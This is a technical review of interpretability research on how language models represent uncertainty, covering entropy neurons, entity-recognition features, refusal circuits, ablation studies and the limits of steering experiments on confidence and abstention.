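A model could have many separate uncertainty signals in its middle layers that all pass through the same few components near the output. Every answer goes through the same final steps. The last layer adds its output to the residual stream, a normalisation step rescales the result, and the unembedding matrix turns it into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials to give probabilities. A component that acts on these steps could change the model's confidence regardless of why it is uncertain.

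### Neurons that flatten the output

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied components of this kind, called entropy neurons. A neuron is a single unit in a feed-forward network, and when active it adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the residual stream. Most neurons in the last layer make particular tokens more or less likely. Entropy neurons have unusually long vectors, but these point in directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions have this property, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into those.

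They still affect the output through the normalisation step, LayerNorm. It subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so the result always has about the same length. Adding length in an ignored direction therefore shrinks the vector's components in other directions.

Suppose the final state has length 10, and three possible next tokens get logits of 4, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, with an entropy of 0.44. An entropy neuron then adds a vector of length 17.3, which is perpendicular to the state and which the unembedding maps to zero. The new length is √(10² + 17.3²) = 20, so the normalisation divides by twice as much and the logits fall to 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the entropy rises to 0.83. The tokens keep the same order, so the model's top prediction is unchanged but less confident.

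To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron's activation at its average value and measured the change in the model's loss, once letting the normalisation adjust and once holding its scale constant. Holding the scale constant made no significant difference for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, but it made the change in loss much smaller for six entropy neurons. They found similar neurons in models from other families, the largest being the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

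In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work with a constant in place of LayerNorm's standard deviation. The entropy neurons became inactive, as the explanation predicts. The largest model's loss rose by only about 0.03, so GPT-2 can predict text nearly as well without this way of adjusting its confidence.

#### What activates them?

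The best-studied trigger is repetition. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of web text followed by the same 100 tokens again. The model was much more confident the second time, since it could copy. When they stopped one entropy neuron from exceeding its average activation on the first pass, the entropy on the second pass fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had evidently been lowering the model's confidence. Disabling induction heads, the attention heads that detect repetition, brought the neuron's activation most of the way back to its first-pass level.

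So this neuron is especially active when the model is *confident*, and its activation doesn't measure doubt here. It works more like a hedge against high-loss mistakes, since in ordinary text it slightly increased the loss when GPT-2 was right and reduced it when GPT-2 was confidently wrong.

Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which move the output towards or away from the overall token frequencies in the training text. These frequencies are the best prediction a model can make without using the context, and they put "the" far ahead of "postmaster". A model would output them exactly if each token's logit were the logarithm of its frequency. A token frequency neuron adds or subtracts a multiple of those logarithms, so unlike an entropy neuron, it can change which token is most likely.

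One such neuron in the model Pythia 410M lowers confidence by suppressing common tokens and boosting rare ones, which seems backwards. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that the model already predicts common tokens more often than they occur, so moving its predictions towards the true frequencies makes those tokens less likely.

Both types of neuron could plausibly be part of a shared circuit, because they act on the whole vocabulary and don't depend on the subject. But these experiments used general web text and repeated passages. They didn't compare missing facts with open-ended questions, so we don't know whether both activate the same entropy neurons. Researchers could test this fairly easily by disabling the neurons on matched prompts of each kind and comparing the changes in entropy.

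These neurons also don't seem to explain why chat models differ in confidence from the base models they come from. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) picked out ten entropy neurons per model and found that base and post-trained versions had mostly the same ones, with very similar weights. However, the selection used only the weights, so the comparison would miss any change in when the neurons are active.

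#### Always-active SAE features

Research using SAEs has found the same mechanism. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, meaning those active on more than 10% of tokens. These features seem to reflect something in the model, although researchers had often suspected they were artefacts of training. When Sun and colleagues removed the subspace the features span and trained a new SAE on what was left, it learned hardly any dense features.

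At layer 25, near the output, 0.4% of SAE features read substantially from the directions that the unembedding almost ignores. Three quarters of these features were frequently active. Removing one pair of them lowered the output entropy, but this effect mostly disappeared when the researchers held the normalisation scale constant. The pair's combined activation also correlated strongly with output entropy. Other features in the group had almost no effect on entropy, so the ignored directions probably have other uses too.

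The paired features point in nearly opposite directions. An SAE feature can't have a negative activation, so the SAE needs two features to represent both directions along one line. Someone counting uncertainty features would count two, though the model has a single dimension. Some of the late-layer uncertainty features that Patel and colleagues suppressed may belong to such pairs.

Entropy neurons alone can't make a model say "I don't know". They leave the ranking of tokens by probability unchanged, so a model that always writes its most likely token gives the same answer with or without them. To decline a question, the model needs another mechanism that makes a different opening more likely.

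### Recognising a name

One such mechanism starts with whether the model recognises the name in the question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then searched for SAE features that were active at the last token of the name in only one group.

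The features that best separated known from unknown entities worked for all four types (players, films, songs and cities). In Gemma 2 2B, the top "unknown" feature responds to a player called Wilson Brown, the misspelled "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the song "Turquoise Submarine". A different feature responds to known entities such as LeBron James, San Francisco and "12 Angry Men". The most general features were in the middle layers.

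Ferrando and colleagues ranked features by their worst separation score across the four types. This favoured general features, but the search could find them only if they existed. The researchers also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the "unknown" features were more active on these titles than the "known" features were.

Steering showed that the features affect behaviour. On 100 questions about unknown entities, strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline nearly every time, for every entity type. Preventing the model from writing along that feature's direction greatly reduced its refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced them slightly, and could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The steering was strong, at about twice the norm of the residual stream, but steering with random features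 at the same strength didn't have these effects. The results were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The SAEs had learned these features from the base model, which nobody had trained to decline questions. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training reused an existing signal. In the base model, the signal may help control factual recall. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made later attention heads, including some that normally retrieve facts about the name, attend less to it.

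They then looked for features that predict wrong answers, this time using the end of the prompt and leaving out refusals. The best one, in the chat version of the older Gemma 2B, predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73 across films, cities and songs. The model refused almost every question about players. This feature is also active on sentences like "The cause of the fire remains under investigation," so it might represent uncertainty as a topic, either as well as or instead of the model's own uncertainty.

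Models' signals for unfamiliar names and for likely errors could be separate, or they could be early and late stages of the same process. It's hard to tell because the clearest examples of the two come from different models and different positions in the prompt. A direct test would strengthen the "unknown name" feature and check whether the error feature becomes more active at the end of the prompt.

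All four entity types also involve the same cause of uncertainty, an unfamiliar name. This is transfer across subjects, which many correctness probes don't achieve, but it isn't transfer from missing knowledge to ambiguity. It may not cover all missing knowledge either, since the postmaster question contains no unfamiliar name and most models have learned plenty about Fargo.

### The "can't answer" circuit

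In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced what happens after name recognition in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's feed-forward networks with transcoder features and mapped which features drove which others on a given prompt. They then tested these maps by changing the features in the original model.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied with an apology that it had no definite record of him. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features that promote this reply. The chat format activates these features, so declining appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names activate them further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball".

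When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt, Haiku named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening those features on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified". But strengthening the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question, and the interventions that worked had to be strong. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also say their maps give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

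The same circuit can explain some hallucinations. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku chose a famous one that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the known-answer features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. Inhibiting the known-answer features enough made Haiku decline. The postmaster question could fail in the same way if recognising Fargo has a similar effect.

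#### Do other kinds of uncertainty reach it?

The "can't answer" features are active both when Haiku responds that it lacks information and when it disputes a question's premise. This is the best sign so far that different problems activate the same group of features, but it isn't conclusive. The tracing experiments used unfamiliar names and authors, and nobody traced a false premise or an ambiguous question to see whether it activates the same features through a different path.

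Lindsey and colleagues did find a structure like this for harmful requests. Features for particular dangers feed into more general "harmful request" features, which then promote refusal. They suggest that the model learns about many kinds of harm in pretraining and that later training links them. Uncertainty could work the same way. The model could learn separate uncertainty signals in pretraining, and chat training could then connect them to a common way of declining. That would fit the Gemma results, but it is still a guess.

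A shared circuit for declining to answer would also have inputs other than uncertainty. In an August 2025 update, Anthropic described telling Haiku to act as a preschool student and then asking it for the square root of 27. Haiku replied "I don't know!" and suggested playing with blocks. It correctly answered 3√3 when it was given no role or told to act as a graduate student. Features for speaking as a child had boosted the features for an unknown answer, even though the model could work out the square root.

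A feature for problems that "cannot easily be solved" also contributed. It was active even when the model answered as a graduate student, so it wasn't enough on its own to prevent an answer. It was inactive when the model, playing a preschooler, gave the square root of 25, and strengthening it there made "I don't know" more likely. The circuit therefore combined the difficulty of the problem with the role the model was playing. This is a single, informally reported case, but it is enough to show that activity in an "I don't know" pathway doesn't always mean the model is unsure.

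A model can probably also have high entropy without activating "can't answer" features. Asking it to name a grey cat produces high entropy but gives it no reason to decline. If so, the cat and postmaster prompts could both involve the entropy neurons, while only the postmaster prompt would activate "can't answer" features, if either did. There would then be at least two shared circuits, one for how widely the model spreads its probability and another for whether it attempts an answer.

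### Removing whole layers

Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, instead tested whether a model's confidence comes from the same components as its answers or from separate components that assess the answer afterwards. They used eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, and five datasets that mostly test factual recall.

Their measure of confidence was a linear probe on the last layer. For each question, they sampled 32 answers and trained the probe to predict the proportion that were correct. It is therefore a correctness probe, though its target is a success rate instead of a single right-or-wrong label. They then disrupted the model in three ways and checked whether the probe's output changed along with the model's performance:

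- **Restoring one state at a time.** They blanked out the words naming the subject of a question, then put back the original internal state at one location. If this recovered half of the lost probability of the right answer, they predicted that it would also recover half of the lost confidence. In most cases, this simple rule explained over 60% of the variance.
- **Removing one component at a time.** They set the output of one attention or feed-forward layer to zero and predicted that accuracy would fall by as much as the probe's output changed. The median share of variance explained was 33%, and the match was better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset.
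- **Removing random sets of components.** They removed each component with a probability of 20% and used regression to estimate its separate effects on accuracy and on the probe. The two sets of effects were more similar than chance in all but one case.

Teplica and colleagues conclude that answering and confidence largely share circuits. Their results make it less likely that confidence comes from a separate checking mechanism in a few layers of its own. But predicting better than chance is only weak evidence that the circuits are largely shared, and in the second experiment the typical prediction left two thirds of the variance unexplained.

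Some of the agreement was also almost inevitable. The probe reads the last layer, so serious damage to any earlier layer will usually affect both the answer and the probe's input. Teplica and colleagues note that removing certain layers can stop a model from writing coherent language at all. And because the probe learned to predict correctness, it may rely on traces of the recalled answer, which would be missing if the model never recalled it.

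The components they removed were also very large, so two kinds of uncertainty could be located in the same component and still have completely separate representations. Llama 3 8B has 32 attention layers and 32 feed-forward layers, and each feed-forward layer contains thousands of neurons. Suppose one neuron in a layer responds only to missing facts and another neuron in that layer responds only to ambiguity. Removing the whole layer disables both, so the two kinds of uncertainty appear to be handled together. Removing the neurons one at a time would show that they are separate.

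Researchers could also mistake a single uncertainty direction for several. Different layers could contribute to that direction depending on the question. Researchers using ablations would then find that different layers matter for different questions, even though those layers all change the same direction.

*SCIURus* also didn't compare kinds of uncertainty. Its datasets mostly involve missing or poorly recalled facts, apart from some preliminary tests on simple maths. One could extend it by removing individual attention heads or small groups of neurons and checking whether the same ones affect hedging on both missing facts and ambiguous questions.

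### Results from newer models

Later studies have followed up parts of this work on newer, mostly small models. In Qwen3-1.7B, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compared three directions for declining a question, obtained from a probe, an SAE feature and direct optimisation. The directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart, yet pushing along any one of them turned most wrong answers into the opening of a refusal. This is consistent with different directions feeding the same output mechanism.

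However, only about a third of those openings led to real refusals. In the rest, the model went on to answer. Forcing the model to write the opening word, without changing its internal state, worked equally well. All three directions may simply make that word more likely.

Qwen's refusals didn't seem to track missing knowledge in general, either. All 147 were to questions about events after its training data ended. It refused none of the 153 obscure questions about earlier events, although it got about two thirds of them wrong. Qwen's default also seems to differ from Claude's. The study found no distinct feature for making up an answer, and suggests that Qwen attempts an answer unless something triggers a refusal.

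In *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) argue against any unified state for declining to answer. They compared answerable questions with impossible ones in several Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. The internal states for the two groups differed clearly, but mostly in directions with little direct effect on the logits. The states for impossible questions also often split into more than a hundred clusters. On this account, models detect that something is wrong but have no common mechanism for turning that detection into "I don't know".

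The clusters are weaker evidence than they may seem. Questions about different subjects would form separate clusters even if uncertainty moved all of them the same distance along one direction. Entropy neurons also show that a signal with little direct effect on the logits can still change the model's confidence through the normalisation step. Ruscio and Thompson checked how the full output responded to a push along the uncertain direction, but their push had a length of 0.001, while the states they report in Llama 3.1 8B have a length of about 18. Rounding in 16-bit arithmetic may therefore have erased much of the push.

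In another test, they connected an uncertainty classifier directly to the logit for a word such as "unsure", and the model began to express doubt. This confirms that the information is available inside the model. The test is weaker evidence of why the model wasn't using that information, because raising the logit far enough would produce the word regardless of the cause.

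## What does steering an uncertainty direction show?

Steering is less drastic than connecting a classifier directly to the logit for "unsure", as Ruscio and Thompson did, because the later layers still run as usual. If pushing the model's activations along a direction v makes it hedge, those layers respond to v, and v is sufficient to change the behaviour. A probe alone can't show this. But the activations may not normally move along v when the model is unsure, and other directions may have the same effect.

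Suppose a model has one direction for missing knowledge and another for ambiguity, and steering along either can make it decline to answer. A researcher who knew only about the first might well call it *the* uncertainty feature. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls a vector that works like this a "control handle" on a concept. Showing that the model represents the concept along that vector requires further evidence.

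*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for the same caution. A small push v changes the logits by roughly Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. If Jn = 0 for some vector n, then J(v + n) = Jv, so v and v + n steer the model in the same way. Yet if n is perpendicular to v and three times as long, v and v + n have a cosine of only 0.32. The paper argues that a great many directions have little or no effect on the logits. That may overstate the number for the full set of logits, since only about a dozen of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 Small have almost no effect through the unembedding. However, steering experiments usually measure a single number, such as how often the model hedges, and many directions leave that number unchanged.

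### One direction, several behaviours

The best steering evidence for a shared signal comes from *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B*, which identifies directions that correlate with uncertainty in the model's answer logits on factual multiple-choice questions. Using logit uncertainty as the label doesn't require knowing whether the answers are right, so the directions avoid the main weakness of correctness probes. The directions transferred to other datasets, to the model's stated confidence, and to its decisions about whether to delegate a question or answer it. Steering along them changed how much the model delegated.

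Ablation had weaker and more selective effects than steering, and the paper concludes that the directions can influence delegation but aren't uniquely necessary for it. There are at least two possible explanations. The model might carry the same uncertainty signal along several directions, so that the signal remains available when one is removed. Or delegation might normally depend on other cues, such as an obscure topic, and steering might supply a cue that the model seldom uses. The first explanation is compatible with a shared signal, while under the second, the directions would be little more than a way to change delegation from outside the model.

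The transfer is also between behaviours, not between causes of uncertainty. A model is unsure on factual multiple-choice questions mostly because it doesn't know a fact or only half remembers it. Nobody has reported whether these directions also respond to a vague question or to a request for a cat's name.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* suggests that the sharing might arise because a model can weakly evaluate its own answers before it is trained to, and later training teaches it to use this ability when reporting confidence and delegating. Ferrando and colleagues suggested something similar about refusals in Gemma.

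#### Steering a model towards or away from answering

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option for declining. To build their steering vector, they took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, half with high confidence and half with low, and subtracted one group's average activation from the other's. Because every answer was right, the vector can't simply be a correctness direction. Their largest push along this vector was 6% of the activation's typical length. On 500 new questions, the model declined 66.5% of the time when pushed towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence.

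This small push has a large effect, but it seems to change mostly Gemma's willingness to answer. At the low-confidence end, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. At the high-confidence end, it answered 93% and got 53.7% right. If its answers to the questions it had answered at the low-confidence end stayed the same, it got about 51% of the additional questions right. So the low-confidence push made Gemma decline many questions it had a fair chance of answering correctly, and did little to single out the ones it would get wrong.

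Kumaran and colleagues argue that steering worked mainly by changing the model's confidence. In their mediation analysis, a shift of probability from the "decline" option to the real answers accounted for 67.1% of the effect, and a change in how the model converts confidence into a decision accounted for 26.2%. But Gemma picked whichever option had the highest probability, so it declined exactly when "decline" had a higher probability than the best real answer. The first mediator is the change in the gap between those two probabilities. It is therefore almost the same as the decision, and we should expect it to explain most of the effect. Kumaran and colleagues also used this gap to choose the high- and low-confidence questions, so the vector may partly encode the choice between declining and answering.

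Their results without steering are better evidence that models normally use confidence. They measured GPT-4o's confidence when it had no option to decline, then offered that option on the same questions. A rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of declining by about 12 points. Confidence predicted declining much better than question difficulty did, although it left most of the variation unexplained.

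### Doubt or reluctance?

Signal-detection theory has a standard way to separate knowing less from being more cautious. Let H be the share of questions a model answers among those it would get right, and F the share it answers among those it would get wrong. The function z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(F), c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The sensitivity d′ measures how well the model tells the two groups apart, and the criterion c measures how reluctant it is to answer. Suppose a model answers 84% of the first group and 50% of the second. Then d′ is about 1 and c is about −0.5. If steering lowers these rates to 50% and 16%, c rises to about +0.5 but d′ stays at about 1. The model has become more reluctant to answer without getting better or worse at recognising its likely errors.

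Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* when they steered models' readiness to act. On questions such as whether it is wise to use a humidifier in a very dry room, steering moved the criterion without a significant change in sensitivity. On a separate benchmark about when to call a software tool, steering raised Mistral-24B's tool-call rate from 37% to 55%, while its accuracy fell by 3 points.

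A direction that represents doubt and one that represents caution could produce the same change in refusals or delegation. Dong and colleagues' result shows why such a change isn't enough to tell which one a direction represents. They weren't steering along an uncertainty direction, though, so their result doesn't settle what such a direction does.

### Changing what the model says about its confidence

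Hedging raises a similar problem, because a direction might change a model's tone without changing its beliefs. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters short factual questions, and had a larger model score how much doubt the answers expressed. They then compared the average activations at the end of questions that drew hedged answers with those at the end of questions that drew plain ones.

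The resulting directions were very similar across three datasets from the middle layers onward. Adding a direction made answers more hedged and subtracting it made them less hedged, and the TriviaQA direction also worked on the other two datasets. Ji and colleagues conclude that a single linear feature governs how much uncertainty a model expresses. But all three datasets contain short factual questions, and the researchers leave for future work how models represent uncertainty from other causes, such as underspecified questions and controversial topics.

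Expressed doubt correlated only moderately with semantic entropy, with average correlations of 0.28 to 0.34 in the three smaller models and 0.60 in Llama-3.1-70B. Part of the mismatch comes from semantic entropy itself. A model that replies "I don't know" in every sample expresses a lot of doubt but has low semantic entropy, because its samples all mean the same thing. On PopQA, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 43% of the questions, the correlation was 0.05. A model's expressed doubt may therefore follow its uncertainty more closely than these correlations suggest.

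They used the direction to make the doubt a model expressed match its semantic entropy. When a question's semantic entropy was high relative to the expressed doubt, they steered the model along the direction in proportion to the gap. This cut confident wrong answers by about 30% on average across four models. The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B's answers changed, averaged over the three datasets.

| Response | Before | After |
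|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48.5% | 46.4% |
| Wrong and confident | 32.4% | 22.3% |
| Wrong but hedged | almost none | 3.4% |
| Refused | 19.1% | 27.9% |

About two thirds of the fall in confident errors came from new refusals, and a third came from errors that the model now hedged. Some of the new refusals also replaced correct answers. The result may still be worthwhile, but it resembles the shift in willingness to answer that steering produced in Gemma.

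Random vectors of similar size also reduced confident errors. On TriviaQA, they lowered the rate from 23.3% to 20.1%, while the hedging direction lowered it to 19.0%, so about three quarters of the benefit came from disturbing the model on the flagged questions. The direction mattered much more on NQ-Open, where random vectors lowered the rate from 40.2% to 35.2% and the hedging direction lowered it to 26.2%.

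#### A direction for the number it states

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, steered numerical confidence. They asked models to rate their chance of solving a problem, without solving it, under eleven prompts that encouraged different levels of confidence. They computed a vector by averaging the difference in activations between high and low ratings of the same question. Since the question stays the same, the vector should mostly capture the difference between prompts that produce high ratings and prompts that produce low ones.

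A vector built from maths problems also changed the confidence models stated on other subjects. It moved Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence on MMLU from 19% to as high as 76% or as low as 4%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure moved the average only between 58% and 69%. Because the models weren't solving problems at the time, this is evidence of a general direction for *stating* confidence, at least in some models.

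A separate probe, trained to predict how often the model would answer each question correctly, had a cosine below 0.04 with a probe for stated confidence. Noise alone could produce a cosine that low. But Miao and Ungar also compared ten-dimensional subspaces for the two quantities and found average angles of 76 to 80 degrees, close to the 79 degrees expected for random subspaces, so the two quantities are less likely to share much linear structure.

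However, a direction that changes only the model's stated confidence under one prompt can interfere with its problem-solving under another. When the model rated its confidence and solved the problem in the same response, the directions for confidence and accuracy had a cosine similarity as low as −0.63, and steering stated confidence also reduced accuracy.

Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to choose a steering strength for each question. In Mistral-7B, this reduced the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points. In effect, they made the model state the probe's prediction as its confidence. The result shows that the information was available and that the model could express it, but the researchers supplied the link between the two.

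### Where stated confidence comes from

To show that a model normally uses a signal, researchers have to trace the signal without relying on steering. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, combined steering with several such tests. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own earlier answer, followed by a line break, instructions for rating its confidence, and a final colon. Each token in a transformer can draw only on the tokens before it, so at the line break the model has no information that a rating will follow. If the model works out its confidence only when asked to rate it, steering at the line break should have no effect.

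Steering at the line break after the answer changed the confidence rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the next token had no effect, even though a probe could decode confidence there too. Steering at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35. These results suggest that the model forms a confidence signal as it finishes its answer, stores it at the line break and reads it out later.

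They then replaced the answer tokens with averages, and the rating fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original state at the line break recovered part of the lost confidence. In another test, they copied the line-break state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, and the rating fell. Copying states between two high-confidence questions didn't have this effect. These tests are more convincing than steering alone because they use states the model itself produced, and the changes stayed within the normal variation between questions.

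With a short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9, blocking attention from the final colon to the line break changed about 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% for a control token. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20% of ratings, at earlier layers. So information seems to pass from the answer to the line break and from there to the rating.

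The effect is far from complete. With the longer original prompt, blocking the link from the line break to the colon had no effect, perhaps because the signal travelled through the tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues regard the stored signal as the main route in the settings they studied, but not the only one.

They also asked what the signal contains. Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence, while six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10%. They interpret the signal as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. The activations may instead reflect uncertainty over competing answers, which the token probabilities of a single answer capture poorly. Comparing the activations with semantic entropy would help separate these explanations.

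The line break played the same role on maths problems and on MMLU, and in Qwen 2.5 7B. This supports a shared route for confidence across subjects. But as with whole layers, different subjects could still use different directions at the same location.

### Entropy without ignorance

Steering along a direction can change output entropy even if the direction is unrelated to missing knowledge. *Language Models Can Coarsely Modulate Entropy Under Instruction* gave open-source models a choice between two options, neither of them correct, and told the models to be as certain or as uncertain as possible. Several models shifted their entropy as instructed, and more explicit prompts worked better. The paper also found a direction linked to these instructions, and steering along it changed entropy even without an instruction.

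The task had no correct answer, so the direction controls how widely a model spreads its probability over options when none is more correct than another. Steering along such a direction might make a model suggest "Smokey" for every grey cat without adding any information about cats. A useful test would be whether the same direction also changes entropy on the postmaster question. If it does, that would suggest a shared control over entropy, but the model could still have separate signals for different sources of uncertainty.

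### Uncertainty that belongs to the text

In *Localization and Steering of Economic Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Wang, Pérez and colleagues studied uncertainty described in the text a model reads. They wrote pairs of statements about the same economic topic, one describing an unpredictable situation and the other a settled one. A forecast that sales will fall by 10% counts as low uncertainty even though the news is bad. Llama-3.1-8B classified at least 98% of the statements correctly.

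One direction came from statements built with fixed templates, and another came from more natural statements written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.50. The natural direction classified the template statements perfectly, but the template direction classified only 67% of the natural statements correctly. Correcting for the covariance between activations raised that accuracy to 95.5%. Adding the template direction at a strength of 7 made the instruction-tuned version of the model label every natural statement "HIGH", and subtracting it made every label "LOW".

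Those flips are weaker evidence than they look. The prompt asked for "HIGH" or "LOW" before presenting the statement, so the direction could partly represent the label the model was about to give. A second experiment avoids this problem by having the model divide $1,000 between a company's stock and safe government debt. Stronger steering towards uncertainty generally led it to buy less stock, though the effect reversed at the smallest positive strength. Beyond a strength of 4 in either direction, the model often ignored its instructions and allocated more than $1,000.

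The model therefore has a direction that tracks uncertainty about the economy, carries over between writing styles and, when steered, affects a decision in a sensible way. This uncertainty can differ from the model's own, just as an investor could be quite sure that the economy is unpredictable and buy bonds for that reason. Someone who found the direction through its effect on cautious behaviour could easily mistake it for the model's own uncertainty. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the two overlap, which would require steering along the economic direction while the model answers trivia questions.

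### When the push itself misleads

Steering strengths differ widely between studies. The largest push in the Gemma abstention experiment was 6% of the activation's length, which turns the activation by at most about 3 degrees. Miao and Ungar's fixed-strength tests used pushes of up to 75%, which turn it by 37 degrees if the push is perpendicular to the activation. When they matched stated confidence to the accuracy probe, they tried pushes of up to twice the activation's length, about as strong as Ferrando and colleagues' steering of known-entity features. A large push may produce states the model never reaches on its own, so the model's response may not reveal how it normally handles uncertainty.

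Comparing a direction with random vectors is a useful control, but a direction that passes can still damage the model. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) steered a model away from fabrication and measured its perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Along one direction, perplexity was 8 at the lowest strength, 48 at double that strength and 276 at triple. Random vectors left it near its normal level. A meaningful direction can therefore do far more damage than a random one, and that damage may cause some of the change in behaviour.

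Steering can also damage a model's answers in ways the usual checks don't detect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen strengthened a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that they had labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Strengthening it reduced the share of answers with such disclaimers from 87.5% to 34.4%, and the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher. A standard test for broken text flagged none of the steered answers, but only 12 of 96 passed a stricter test for repetition, compared with 89 before steering.

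A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result. Weakening it reduced disclaimers from 97% to 61% and made every answer use a collective "we", while the text stayed as varied as before. The feature's label described when it was active but omitted one of its effects. Such omissions may be uncommon, since a search through 50 of Qwen's features found no other clear case. But a researcher who tested an "uncertainty" feature at only one strength could not notice the omission.

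Steering can also affect performance on unrelated tasks. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) steered a direction involved in tracking false beliefs. On 225 simple questions about where something was, which didn't involve anyone's beliefs, the average probability of the correct answer fell from 0.90 to 0.63. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) measured how consistently steering 300 SAE features in each of four models affected the output, and how much it disturbed other features. Simple statistics, such as how close a feature's direction is to others, helped predict both in advance, but the most useful statistic differed between models.

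#### Changing the response format

Some of a steering effect may also come from the words used for the answer. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) steered along a direction for judging whether something is correct. When "Yes" meant correct, each unit of steering moved the logits towards that verdict by 2.39. The effect was 1.30 when "A" meant correct and 0.46 when "B" did. Random directions had almost no effect. If the direction carried only the judgment, swapping the letters shouldn't have mattered. By a simple estimate, the judgment accounts for 0.88, the average of the two letter formats, and a preference for "A" adds 0.42 when "A" means correct and subtracts 0.42 when "B" does.

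Uncertainty researchers could use this test by asking the model both "Are you sure?" and "Are you unsure?" A direction that represents doubt should make the model more likely to answer "No" to the first question and "Yes" to the second.

#### Weak steering is ambiguous too

A direction that fails to steer may still track something real. Ying and colleagues' general truth directions detected falsehood well but steered poorly. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studied conflicting instructions, the direction that best separated the cases reached only 0.156 on a measure of successful steering, while another reached 0.530. *The Confidence Manifold* does report an effect from steering. Accuracy on TruthfulQA differed by 9.1 points between the strongest pushes in opposite directions along a correctness vector, but barely differed with random vectors. The paper scored answers by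 the words they shared with right and wrong reference answers, so a change in wording might account for part of that difference.

Weak steering could be a clue that a vector mixes several kinds of uncertainty. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that vectors work better when the activation differences used to build them point the same way. In the earlier example, the perpendicular features for missing knowledge and ambiguity each had a cosine of only 0.71 with the mixed vector. With a single shared direction and no noise, the cosine would be 1. Noise lowers both figures, so researchers would need to compare the mixed vector with vectors built from each kind of uncertainty alone. They could then steer with the missing-knowledge vector while the model answers an ambiguous question, and check whether it asks what the user means or just says that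 it doesn't know.

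## Does an unclear image register like a missing fact?

Researchers could also steer with a missing-knowledge vector while a model processes the blurred road sign, because vision-language models handle images and text in the same layers. Such a model cuts the image into small patches, and a vision encoder turns the patches into vectors. A small network then maps each vector to the width of the residual stream, and the language model treats the results like tokens. LLaVA, a widely used open model, has 576 of these image tokens, according to *HARMONY* (2025). The question usually comes after them, so its tokens can gather visual information through attention. (Some models instead read the image through extra attention layers.)

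A shared uncertainty feature is therefore possible. A blurred sign could move the residual stream along the same direction as the question about Fargo's postmaster does. But the encoder could instead represent blur along directions that text inputs never activate, and later layers might never connect those directions to missing facts.

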